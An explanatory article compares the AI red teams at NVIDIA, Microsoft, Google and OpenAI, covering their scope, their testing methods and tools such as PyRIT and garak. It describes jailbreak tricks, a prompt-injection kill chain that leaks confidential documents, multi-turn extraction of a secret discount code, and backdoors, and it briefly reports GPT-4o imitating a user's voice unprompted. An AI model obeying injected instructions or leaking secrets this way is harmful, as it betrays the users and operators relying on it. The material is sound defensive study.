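# NVIDIA's AI Red Team Compared with Those of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI

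## The four teams and what each one tests

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, or trying to make it misbehave, to find its flaws. The name comes from the military. According to Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, the US Defense Department ran Cold War exercises in which a red team played the Soviets and a blue team played the Americans and their allies. Computer security specialists adopted the term some decades ago. Companies employed red teams to break into their systems so that defenders could fix the holes before a real intruder arrived. Red teams later began testing AI systems too, and the work changed after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, because anyone who could write English could now attack a model by typing to it.

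NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google each have an AI red team. OpenAI is better known for a network of outside testers. Most of what the public knows about all four comes from the companies themselves.

### Security and content

In one case Microsoft has published, an AI application for processing video used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video component. The old copy had a well-known vulnerability: an attacker could make the server send requests on the attacker's behalf, then gain higher privileges on the system. The flaw was in ordinary software, not in the AI model. This kind of testing, called security red teaming, checks whether an attacker can steal data, run code, or alter or disable a system that contains AI.

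Content red teaming tests whether a model will produce harmful, biased or forbidden output, and doesn't involve breaking into a system. For example, a user tells a chatbot to play a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her days at the napalm factory, to see what the story includes. This prompt is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its makers trained it to refuse. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) lists it among the tricks people used on early chatbots.

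NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a post from 2025, puts the distinction formally. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) NVIDIA defines the whole activity as systematic testing of AI models, and of systems containing them, for vulnerabilities and behaviours that pose a risk to the systems running or using the models. It then divides the activity in two:

- **Security red teaming** assesses how well the model and the system around it withstand attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. In plainer words: secrets stay secret, nobody tampers with anything, and the service keeps running.
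- **Content-based red teaming** assesses whether an adversary can push the model into output that violates a "behavior contract", which the model's documentation may spell out or which may be implicit. Bigoted text and instructions for crimes violate it. So do promises that the model makes on its owner's behalf.

NVIDIA expects security testers to have a traditional security background. Content testers usually need an ethics or legal team to judge how much a finding matters.

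NVIDIA also mentions a rougher division used in the industry, in which security testers examine the systems that lead up to the model's output and then display it, and content testers examine the output itself. This division works badly for agents, which are AI models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account. For example, an agent might read a web page in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, and then email a private file to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works by putting instructions into the text a model reads so that the model follows them. The rougher division would treat the leak of the file as a content problem because the fault appears in the model's output. NVIDIA's formal definition works better here because it counts prompt injection as a security matter when the attacker uses it to violate a security property.

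### The interviews behind NVIDIA's definition

NVIDIA took part of its definition from the *Summon a Demon* study, and one of the study's three authors, Leon Derczynski, works at NVIDIA. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee whom else to talk to. Interviewees included Microsoft and Google staff, an artist, and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages in 1,603 minutes of video and built their account from the labels, a method sociologists call grounded theory. This method is suited to finding out what people do, but it can't measure how common each practice is, so the researchers mostly decline to give counts.

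They came away with a catalogue of 35 techniques in twelve strategies, which they sorted into five categories:

- Language: write the request in Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish to a person.
- Rhetoric: ask how to make more paper clips, then for a million tons of them, and keep going.
- Possible worlds: have the model imagine a computer on which every website exists.
- Fictionalizing: ask for the forbidden thing as a poem.
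- Stratagems: press "regenerate" until something slips through.

(One technique, the stop sequence, which makes a model treat the user's input as finished, appears under two strategies. The distinct techniques number 34.)

Inie and colleagues also define LLM red teaming by five characteristics. People who do it look for limits, mean no harm, work by hand, borrow from one another and have an "alchemist mindset", which means they mix things and watch what happens without claiming to understand the model. The manual work and the lack of malice owe much to the choice of interviewees, because the researchers wanted to study people who write prompts by hand and recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly. NVIDIA seems to have taken its vocabulary of attacks from the study more than its definition. Its post repeats all five characteristics, but its formal definition requires neither manual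 work nor good intentions. That definition also begins with the word "systematically", although most of the interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts.

### Where the teams came from

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018 with the traditional staff of cybersecurity experts. Elsewhere in the company, Forough Poursabzi was leading studies of whether generative AI could do harm, either through deliberate misuse or through defects missed in training. Microsoft calls this field responsible AI, which covers harms to users and society rather than security. According to Ray, the groups joined forces and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. The members speak 17 languages and work separately from the product developers. Ray, writing in 2024, still places Poursabzi in Aether, Microsoft's internal group on AI ethics,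 so the members may work as one team without all reporting to the same part of the company.

NVIDIA publicly introduced its AI Red Team in June 2023. It described a group of data scientists and offensive security professionals, who attack systems for a living, working within information security, but gave no headcount. The team's place in information security is reflected in the three kinds of risk it set out to find. Technical risk means that a vulnerability lets someone compromise a system, reputational risk means that a model's behaviour reflects badly on NVIDIA, and compliance risk means fines or lost business. NVIDIA is pleased that combining the two professions has led to security staff appearing on academic papers and data scientists getting credit for CVEs (entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities).

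Google's announcement followed in July 2023, as Security Boulevard's *Google Launches Red Team to Secure AI Systems Against Attacks* (2023) reported. Google already had a conventional red team, more than a decade old, whose hackers imitate attackers ranging from hostile states to disgruntled insiders. It added the AI Red Team alongside that group to provide the extra expertise needed to attack AI. The launch report, by Daniel Fabian, who heads Google's red teams, and his colleague Crisp, has a section on collaboration with traditional red teams. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, an undated conference talk by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, presented a "team of teams" that included a combined red and blue team under Mikel Rodriguez at DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory.

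OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, unlike the other teams, is a pool of outsiders. OpenAI brought in experts ad hoc until it launched the network in September 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and it took applications until 1 December of that year (OpenAI, 2023). Members might give as little as five hours a year and would not necessarily test every new model. Cybersecurity was only one of the 26 fields of interest in the call for applications, which ranged from anthropology to steganography (hiding messages). Applicants did not need technical ability.

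OpenAI also red-teams its own systems internally, but it has disclosed far more about its automated red teaming than about the staff who do this work. *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI's submission to the US standards agency, distinguishes internal red teaming by a dedicated staff team, external red teaming and automated red teaming, but deals almost entirely with the external kind. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its internal automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas browser. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, on "investing heavily" in such methods.

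The fullest account is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and uses only internally. In a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. It also successfully attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. In the same announcement, OpenAI calls human red teaming a critical part of its safety work but does not describe the people who do it.

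### Who tests what

| Company | Who does security testing | Who does content testing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Team | AI Red Team |
| NVIDIA | AI Red Team | AI Red Team's framework includes it; a separate "LLM red team" also exists |
| Google | AI Red Team, with the conventional red team | Mainly Trust and Safety; a research group builds tests |
| OpenAI | Internal testers and GPT‑Red, with some outside help | Largely the outside network |

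Microsoft reports that its AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. The team's published cases range from the FFmpeg vulnerability to a study of how chatbots respond to users in distress. The chatbot study involves no attacker, which Microsoft's scheme for recording findings allows for by letting the person who triggers a failure be "adversarial or benign".

NVIDIA's row is the least clear. Its 2023 framework made "harm and abuse" one of four phases of an assessment, alongside reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities and model vulnerabilities. This phase covers models that someone can misuse, models with unintended bias, and models that don't fit the setting where they run. But NVIDIA also wrote that any phase could go to whichever team had the skills, and for harm and abuse it named responsible AI teams. The AI Red Team said it preferred to have all these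 skills "on the same or adjacent teams". By 2025 NVIDIA seems to have settled on adjacent teams. It now describes "a skilled LLM red team and a skilled AI red team", both of which check models and infrastructure before a release. The description does not assign content to the LLM red team and security to the AI red team.

Google's AI Red Team keeps closest to the old idea of playing the enemy. An exercise starts with a decision about who the attacker is and what that attacker wants, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*. They argue that a model on its own is rarely worth attacking, except to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Trouble begins once a product gives the model sensitive data and the power to act, for example to unlock a front door. The list of attacks that Google published in 2023 fits this focus:

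- prompt attacks
- extraction of training data
- hidden backdoors in a model
- adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model misreads them
- data poisoning, the planting of bad training data
- exfiltration, the theft of the model itself

The AI Red Team's findings can still concern privacy or abuse, but the content specialists work in other groups. Trust and Safety handles content abuse red teaming, and the AI Red Team draws on its insights. Google Research (2023) also described BRAIDS, a group that builds tools for finding ethical and safety risks in generative products. In August 2026, Fabian (2026) wrote in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* that the mission of preparing for real-world attackers had not changed, although he now expects those attackers to use agents.

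OpenAI defines red teaming broadly enough to cover everything above. Its submission to the standards agency included harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and "infrastructural threats", and like Microsoft it counted harm that follows from an innocent request. In practice the outsiders work mainly on what a model can do and say, such as whether it gives real help to someone with a dangerous plan in biology, but they have also tested security. One product they tested was ChatGPT agent, which browses and acts for the user. VentureBeat reported that the network submitted 110 attacks, from prompt injections to attempts to extract biological information, and that 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI also worked with CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, on a security test of the same product, which OpenAI described as an addition to its own internal testing.

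### Does scope follow the product?

An easy explanation is that each company tests for the trouble its own products can cause. Microsoft offers its Copilot assistants to office workers and consumers, so it needs both kinds of testing. OpenAI builds some of the most capable general models, so it recruits biologists. NVIDIA mostly supplies parts. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists NVIDIA's main AI products as model files, containers (a model bundled with the software it needs to run), web access for trying out models, and AI built into products such as robots and vehicles. A customer who downloads a model file builds the rest of the system, so one would expect NVIDIA to care most about the security of its own pipeline.

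NVIDIA states in the same document that frontier AI models "are not currently under development" at the company, which provides a way to test the explanation. If a team's scope depends on what its company builds, NVIDIA should have little reason to look for the dangers associated with such models.

The assessment has two stages. First, staff score a planned model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest score counts. A frontier model gets a 5 automatically and needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. A detailed review follows, in which each hazard gets a number:

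risk = likelihood × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Likelihood runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with more points for a hazard that is harder to detect or predict. The total therefore runs from 1 to 64. In a sample entry for disinformation, three controls bring the risk down from 49 to 5. (No combination of the published values actually gives 49, so the example is best read as a sketch.)

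Simkin and colleagues name four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Much of what they promise is conditional. For instance, NVIDIA will restrict access to a model's weights if the model shows frontier capabilities before release. The explanation fits these promises, but it accounts less well for testing for ordinary harmful output. They also describe human experts who try to draw "harmful, biased, or disallowed outputs" from a model and who attack each of its safeguards separately, and in 2025 NVIDIA had an LLM red team doing release checks even though it had no frontier model. Evidently, a company can need content red teaming just because it publishes models that write text.

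Google also doesn't fit the explanation, because it builds frontier models but its AI Red Team still concentrates on attackers. What a company sells may predict fairly well what somebody in the company will test, but it is a poor guide to which team will do it. The history of each organisation seems to explain that better. Microsoft's security testers and responsible AI researchers chose to combine, whereas Google already had an established red team and left content abuse with Trust and Safety.

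NVIDIA does not appear to have revised its assessment of frontier models. The assessment is dated August 2025, but METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had already included it in a list of twelve such policies that March. A later version of the list, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives version numbers for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not for NVIDIA's.

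NVIDIA's models have advanced since then. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that NVIDIA was expanding its open-model strategy and that companies including CrowdStrike and ServiceNow were deploying its Nemotron models. In June, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model that it calls "frontier-scale" (NVIDIA, 2026). Yet NVIDIA's glossary page *What Are Frontier Models?* still treats Nemotron as something to combine with frontier models, not as one of them.

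These descriptions can all be true because "frontier-scale" refers to size, while the assessment is based on capability. Simkin and colleagues reserve "frontier" for a model that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, so one that only equals its best rival does not count. NVIDIA could therefore improve Nemotron considerably before it had to withdraw the statement.

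## How each team plans and runs a test

Each team starts from a different question when deciding what to look for in a test. NVIDIA's team asks where in a system a flaw belongs, Microsoft's asks what harm could follow, Google's asks who would attack, and OpenAI's asks what it doesn't yet know about a new model.

### NVIDIA's grid

The framework NVIDIA published in 2023 works like a worksheet. The three risks (technical, reputational and compliance) are at the top. Below them, the four assessment phases form a grid with eight stages in the life of a machine-learning system: ideation, data collection, data processing, training, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and end-of-life. The framework also has space for the technologies in use and the networks they run on. NVIDIA cares more about having a place for everything than about where each technology goes.

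The reconnaissance phase uses techniques from MITRE ATT&CK and MITRE ATLAS, public catalogues of attacks on ordinary computer systems and AI systems respectively. The model vulnerabilities phase draws on academic research into attacks such as evasion (inputs that fool a model), inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's behaviour) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data).

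NVIDIA suggests seven scenarios for a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an incident without touching a live system. In one, somebody has left a cloud storage folder open to the public. It holds production models, and an outsider has got in and changed some files. NVIDIA supplies questions, such as whether the people responsible for the models would notice a change, but leaves the answers to the reader. A plausible set looks like this:

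- Reconnaissance: the outsider probably found the folder by scanning, so staff check whether any log recorded it.
- Technical vulnerabilities: the folder had the wrong permissions, an ordinary mistake that has nothing to do with AI.
- Model vulnerabilities: the outsider could have copied the models, planted a backdoor in one or poisoned any training data stored there.
- Harm and abuse: an altered model might give customers biased or dangerous answers.

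The development stages help show how far the damage has spread. An altered production model affects customers immediately, while altered training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. The incident begins as a technical risk, but becomes a reputational risk if a customer encounters the altered model and a compliance risk if the folder held personal data.

The grid also shows where to put barriers. For example, researchers like to store models as pickles, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens it. NVIDIA suggests allowing pickles in development but making staff convert models to a safer format for production. This would make it harder for an outsider who hid code in a pickle to run it on a production server.

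NVIDIA acknowledges that the framework organises work without prescribing it. The framework has no rules for choosing a target, deciding how long to test or closing a finding.

### The AI Kill Chain and the agent tests

The grid says little about the order in which an attack unfolds. NVIDIA filled that gap in September 2025 by adapting the Cyber Kill Chain, a security model that divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can interrupt it. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* works through the example of a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers:

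1. Recon: the attacker learns that the chatbot's document store also takes in comments from a public forum.
2. Poison: the attacker posts a comment with a hidden instruction in it.
3. Hijack: another user asks about the same topic. The chatbot retrieves the comment, and the model obeys it by packing confidential documents into its answer.
4. Persist: the comment stays in the store, ready for the next user.
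5. Impact: the user's browser loads the answer and in doing so sends the documents to the attacker.

Each stage has its own defence. The company can filter forum comments before storing them, or have the model process public and confidential text separately so that a hijacked model has no confidential text to leak. It can also log which sources went into each answer and strip web addresses from the output. Attacks on agents have an extra stage, "iterate/pivot", because an attacker who controls an agent can rewrite its goals or have it fetch new instructions each round. The chatbot in the example follows fixed steps, so the attack does not reach this stage.

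The team has since tested agents for six months, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. It reported in July 2026, in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, that the exploitable ones usually had the same faults:

- The agent had no access control. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network.
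- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted outgoing network connections.
- Passwords and keys were in plain text where the agent could read them.

The most common defence the testers met was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. They routinely got past it, for instance by claiming to be administrators or by leading the agent on in small steps. NVIDIA therefore wants controls outside the model, where persuasion doesn't work. Part of its evidence is that strict network limits forced the testers to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. Even then, they could often get credentials out through the chat window. NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so readers can't calculate how common the faults were.

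### Microsoft works backwards from the harm

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out the five parts of Microsoft's threat model, its scheme for describing an attack or failure:

- System: the model or application under test.
- Actor: the person the testers imitate, either an attacker or an ordinary user.
- TTPs: tactics, techniques and procedures, which means the broad stages of an attack, the methods at each stage and the steps that reproduce it.
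- Weakness: whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- Impact: what happens as a result.

A scammer might email someone whose AI assistant summarises their inbox, and hide in the email an instruction for the assistant to show a malicious link. The assistant is the system and the scammer is the actor. The weakness is that models have trouble telling instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

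Testers begin planning with impact, the last part of the scheme. They identify what damage the product could do in the real world, then work back to how somebody might cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this yields more useful findings than starting from a list of attacks.

They base their advice on more than 80 operations since 2021, covering over 100 products. The products divide into models, usually hosted in the cloud, and systems that build a model into a copilot, a plugin or some other application or feature. In 2021 the team looked mainly at application security, but its operations have increasingly probed for responsible AI harms. The eight lessons are:

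1. *Understand what the system can do and where it is applied.* A small model that can't read Base64 doesn't need testing with Base64 attacks. The same model poses more risk summarising patient records than helping with fiction.
2. *You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system.* Gradient attacks use a model's internal mathematics to calculate a harmful input. Simple tricks often work as well: one image-reading model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers put the words on a picture.
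3. *AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking.* Existing test sets measure harms that people already know about.
4. *Automation can help cover more of the risk landscape.* Models don't answer the same way every time, so testers need many attempts to estimate how often a failure happens.
5. *The human element is crucial.* A model can judge whether text contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine or weapons, where the team has called in specialists.
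6. *Responsible AI harms are pervasive but difficult to measure.* Testers may not know how often a harmful answer will recur, why it appeared or whether everyone would call it harmful.
7. *Language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones.* Old flaws such as outdated components remain, and prompt injection joins them.
8. *The work will never be complete.* The practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

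A comparison of two published cases best illustrates the sixth lesson. In the FFmpeg case, the testers scanned the application's services, uploaded a malicious video file and reached internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Anyone could then repeat the attack to check the fix.

In the other case, the testers examined whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes. They wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The actor was an average user, not an attacker. There was no single faulty component to replace, and one picture of a female secretary doesn't prove that the generator stereotypes, so the finding has to be a proportion, and someone must decide which proportion is acceptable. Bullwinkel and colleagues print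 four sample images but don't give a tally or describe a fix.

### Google chooses an attacker

Google uses "red teaming" more narrowly. In *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems*, Fabian and Crisp (2023) reserve the term for a full simulation of an attacker who pursues a specific goal in a specific scenario. They call hunting for prompts that produce bad output "adversarial testing" and expect a product's engineers to do it. By that definition, much of what OpenAI calls red teaming would be adversarial testing.

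They illustrate the six attack types on Google's list with invented cases:

| Attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt attack | A phishing email contains invisible text that tells an AI filter to classify it as legitimate |
| Training data extraction | Someone types the start of a sentence about a colleague's absences, and an email autocomplete model finishes it from private messages |
| Backdoor | A student retrains an essay grader to give top marks to any essay containing "Serendipity" |
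| Adversarial example | A user adds calculated noise to a selfie, and a photo site takes them for a celebrity |
| Data poisoning | A student gets the same top marks by inserting "Serendipity" into the best essays in the training data |
| Exfiltration | A rival resells access to a model, saves the questions and answers, and trains a copy on them |

Red teaming is one tool within Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of six principles introduced in June 2023. The principles are to extend established security practice to AI, bring AI into the company's detection and response work, automate defences, keep controls consistent across platforms, adjust them through faster feedback, and assess AI risks in their business setting. Fabian and Crisp expect most attacks on AI systems to be routine cyber threats, which is why much of the framework is ordinary security.

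To choose realistic attackers, Google's AI Red Team uses reports from the company's threat intelligence groups, including Mandiant, which track real intruders. Fabian and Rosenblatt acknowledge that real attacks on AI have so far been rare, so the team also reads new research, including Google DeepMind's, and sorts the attacks that would work on a real product from those that are still theoretical. The method depends heavily on that judgement, and Google doesn't publish the scenarios it rejects.

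During an exercise, Google's testers may attack only systems that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they create synthetic accounts to attack so that they never touch real customer data. They keep a detailed log, which protects them if someone questions their actions and lets defenders tell the exercise from a real intrusion. Afterwards, the two sides compare the log with what the defenders noticed, so the exercise tests Google's ability to catch an attacker as well as the product's ability to resist one.

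The team writes up the results as attack narratives for the relevant staff. Fabian and Crisp say that some attacks have no simple fix, and recommend retesting old targets whenever the team develops a new technique.

### OpenAI's campaigns

OpenAI calls a red-teaming effort with a defined scope a "campaign." *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes four steps in a campaign.

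OpenAI's staff list the open questions about a model and the threats worth considering, then recruit outside testers with relevant expertise. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misinformation and bias. The outside testers can then add to the list or make it more specific.

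**Choosing the version.** A model changes a great deal before release, so the version determines what the testers can learn. OpenAI distinguishes four levels of access:

| Version | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Finding early capabilities and underlying risks | Harder to use, may not show the model's full ability, and needs extra technical work |
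| Before release, some safeguards | Testing refusals and abilities added by later training | Safety still differs from that of the final product |
| Before release, model and system safeguards | Testing protections around the model as well | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live product |
| After release | Testing everything a user meets, including tools and enforcement | The public already has it |

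Before a test, testers get instructions and an interface. Programming access lets them run many tests quickly, the ordinary product shows them what users will see, and a dedicated feedback platform can display several answers side by side. Testers usually record the prompt, the response, the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for it.

**Using the results.** OpenAI staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they may write a new one or change how they want the model to behave. Testers of GPT-4o, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI then built evaluations that detect any departure from the approved voices.

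The results can also become automated tests. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the ones the testers had used. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten each bad prompt. OpenAI could repeat the test on later versions without rehiring the testers. Ahmad and colleagues consider automated tests essential because red-teaming campaigns take a lot of time and money, and their findings go out of date as a model changes.

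### Is a red-team finding a benchmark?

NVIDIA and Microsoft both distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which seems at odds with OpenAI's practice. NVIDIA argues that a developer can patch a model against the prompts in a public benchmark, so a perfect score doesn't prove that the model is secure, though a low score does show weakness. Red teamers look for something new, and a single success shows that the model can fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft add that a benchmark can't test for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

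Both arguments are compatible with turning a discovery into a test afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect findings to inform new benchmarks, and NVIDIA stores exploits in garak, its testing tool, to try them on other models. Simkin and colleagues treat a garak run before release as a "highest-priority assessment". So the companies mostly agree that people should explore first and automated tools should then test for what they found.

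NVIDIA's objection still applies to the resulting tests, because once a failure has an automated test, OpenAI's developers can improve the score without fixing similar failures. Keeping the prompts private helps only against outsiders who might tune a model to them. The converted tests are good for detecting when an old problem has returned, but a new campaign is still better for finding new problems.

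### From findings to release

Of the four companies, NVIDIA is the most direct about what happens when a model tests badly. It says it postpones the release of a model that falls short of expectations until staff have revised it, but it doesn't name a release it has held back. The results go into Model Card++, an expanded version of the document that tells users how a model works and how well it performs. Model Card++ has four subcards, on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security.

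Who must approve a model depends on the risk score described earlier. A 5 goes to an independent committee, and a 4 requires approval from the head of the business unit. For a 3, engineers document the results, which are reviewed periodically. For a 1 or 2, documentation is enough. The score can change after a product is built. For example, moving a model from transport to defence raises it from 3 to 4, and Simkin and colleagues would then require the head of the business unit to approve the new version before release.

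At Microsoft, the AI Red Team only identifies risks, while partner teams run the safety benchmarks and product teams develop the fixes. Microsoft repeated the cycle of attack and repair several times for its Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't describe a rule for when a finding stops a release at Microsoft, and Fabian and Rosenblatt don't describe one for Google. At Google, the attack narratives inform development and security spending.

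OpenAI reports its testing in system cards. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids the release of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

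In September 2026 Astra became the first model to reach the Critical level, which it did for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, and includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

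OpenAI has since paid more attention to safety work before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after public release. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues described external red teaming as one of several tools for assessing risk. They also wrote that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders, but OpenAI set the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework itself.

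### Models, systems and the question of whether to build

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that the field has lost sight of red teaming's original purpose. They say military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in individual existing models. They propose red teaming at seven stages, from inception to retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They do not test the proposal, and they concede that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

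Majumdar and colleagues' criticism that red teams look only at models fits OpenAI's campaigns best, though only in part. A campaign often begins with a new model and its capabilities, but later levels of access include the safeguards, tools and enforcement around it. The criticism hardly fits Google, whose testers may combine an attack on a model with an ordinary break-in. It doesn't fit Microsoft's method either, and Majumdar and colleagues cite Bullwinkel and colleagues to support their criticism. Almost all the faults found in NVIDIA's agent tests were in what surrounded the model.

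The complaint about timing is harder to answer, because Microsoft's testers need a product to test, Google's need a target, and OpenAI's need a version of the model. On paper, NVIDIA comes closest to what Majumdar and colleagues want, since its grid runs from ideation to end-of-life and its preliminary risk assessment takes place during design. But NVIDIA uses that assessment to score a planned model and decide how much scrutiny it gets. It hasn't published a case in which its red team examined an idea at the ideation stage and advised against building it.

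## The tools they give away and how these work

### Counterfit

Microsoft released Counterfit, a free tool for attacking AI systems, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. It runs from the command line and automates attacks in bulk. According to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021), Microsoft built it for its own red team, and other organisations could use it to try to evade or steal models. To evade a fraud detector, for instance, an attacker might adjust the details of a fraudulent payment until the detector lets it through. Counterfit also keeps logs that help developers understand why a model failed.

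By 2024 the team had moved on from Counterfit. Microsoft (2024) still considered it useful for traditional machine learning, but found that it did not meet the team's needs for generative AI, where both the principles and the possible attacks had changed. One difference is how to tell whether an attack worked. In the fraud example, a simple program can check whether the payment went through, but a chatbot answers in sentences, so someone has to read them to judge the result.

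### PyRIT

Microsoft's replacement, PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), began in 2022 as a collection of one-off scripts. Microsoft released it in February 2024. In one exercise on a Copilot assistant, the red team picked a type of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies in hours instead of weeks. The claimed time saving doesn't show how accurate the scores were. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation.

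Microsoft's *Architecture* compares PyRIT's parts to Lego bricks, because a tester can swap any of them:

- Datasets hold the raw material, such as prompts, jailbreak templates and images.
- Converters change a prompt before it goes out. They can translate it, turn it into a Word document or print it over a picture, and testers can chain several together.
- Targets receive the prompt. A target is usually a model, but it can be a storage folder that another AI system will read later, which is how a tester plants a prompt injection.
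- Attack strategies put the other parts together. Some send a single message and others carry on a conversation.
- Scorers judge what came back. They can give a yes or no, a point on a scale or a category.
- Memory keeps the prompts, replies and scores in a database.

In an invented example, a conversation test might check whether a shop's chatbot reveals a staff discount code that it must keep secret.

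1. The tester sets the goal (get the code) and picks Crescendo, a strategy that starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps.
2. A second model, the attacker, writes an opening question about how the shop's discounts work.
3. A converter translates the question into French, because the tester suspects that the chatbot guards the code less carefully in French.
4. The chatbot replies, and PyRIT stores the exchange in memory.
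5. A third model acts as scorer and checks the reply for the code. It isn't there.
6. The attacker model receives the reply and the score, then writes a slightly bolder question. The loop continues until the code appears or the test reaches its limit on turns.

In Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, members of Microsoft's team explain that a person can step into this loop to edit the attacker's message before it goes out and to make the final decision on the score. Many commercial models refuse to write attacks, so choosing the attacker model takes some work. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models as the attacker.

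PyRIT reached version 1.0 on 24 July 2026. According to *PyRIT Évaluer*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake that cites the release notes, the update renamed core concepts, changed how PyRIT stores conversations and dropped support for older scripts. It also added techniques from NVIDIA's tool, garak, such as web injection, which tries to make a model produce code that will run in a reader's browser.

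Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* shows PyRIT 0.12.1 running a test modelled on one from NVIDIA's garak, with the same default data. The test encodes slurs or malicious web code in one of 17 ways, including Morse code and Braille, and asks the model to decode the text. In the sample run, GPT-4o decoded and repeated the text in 18 of 20 Base64 attempts.

Microsoft also builds PyRIT into a commercial product. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (Microsoft, 2025) announced a preview of an automated tester in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The tester uses PyRIT's attacks to probe a customer's model or application. Microsoft (2025) extended the preview to agents in November of that year. A company can therefore use the red team's attack methods without assembling the parts itself.

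### garak

Leon Derczynski, one of the researchers behind the *Summon a Demon* interviews, started garak in 2023. The project later moved to NVIDIA's account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming & Assessment Kit and is also that of a tailor and former spy in *Star Trek*.

According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, version 0.18.0 of garak has more than 190 probes, which are ready-made tests for particular weaknesses. A "generator" connects garak to the model or complete application under test. A probe sends prompts through this connection, and optional "buffs" can paraphrase, translate or encode them first. Detectors check each reply for the failure the probe is meant to provoke, and an evaluator adds up the results.

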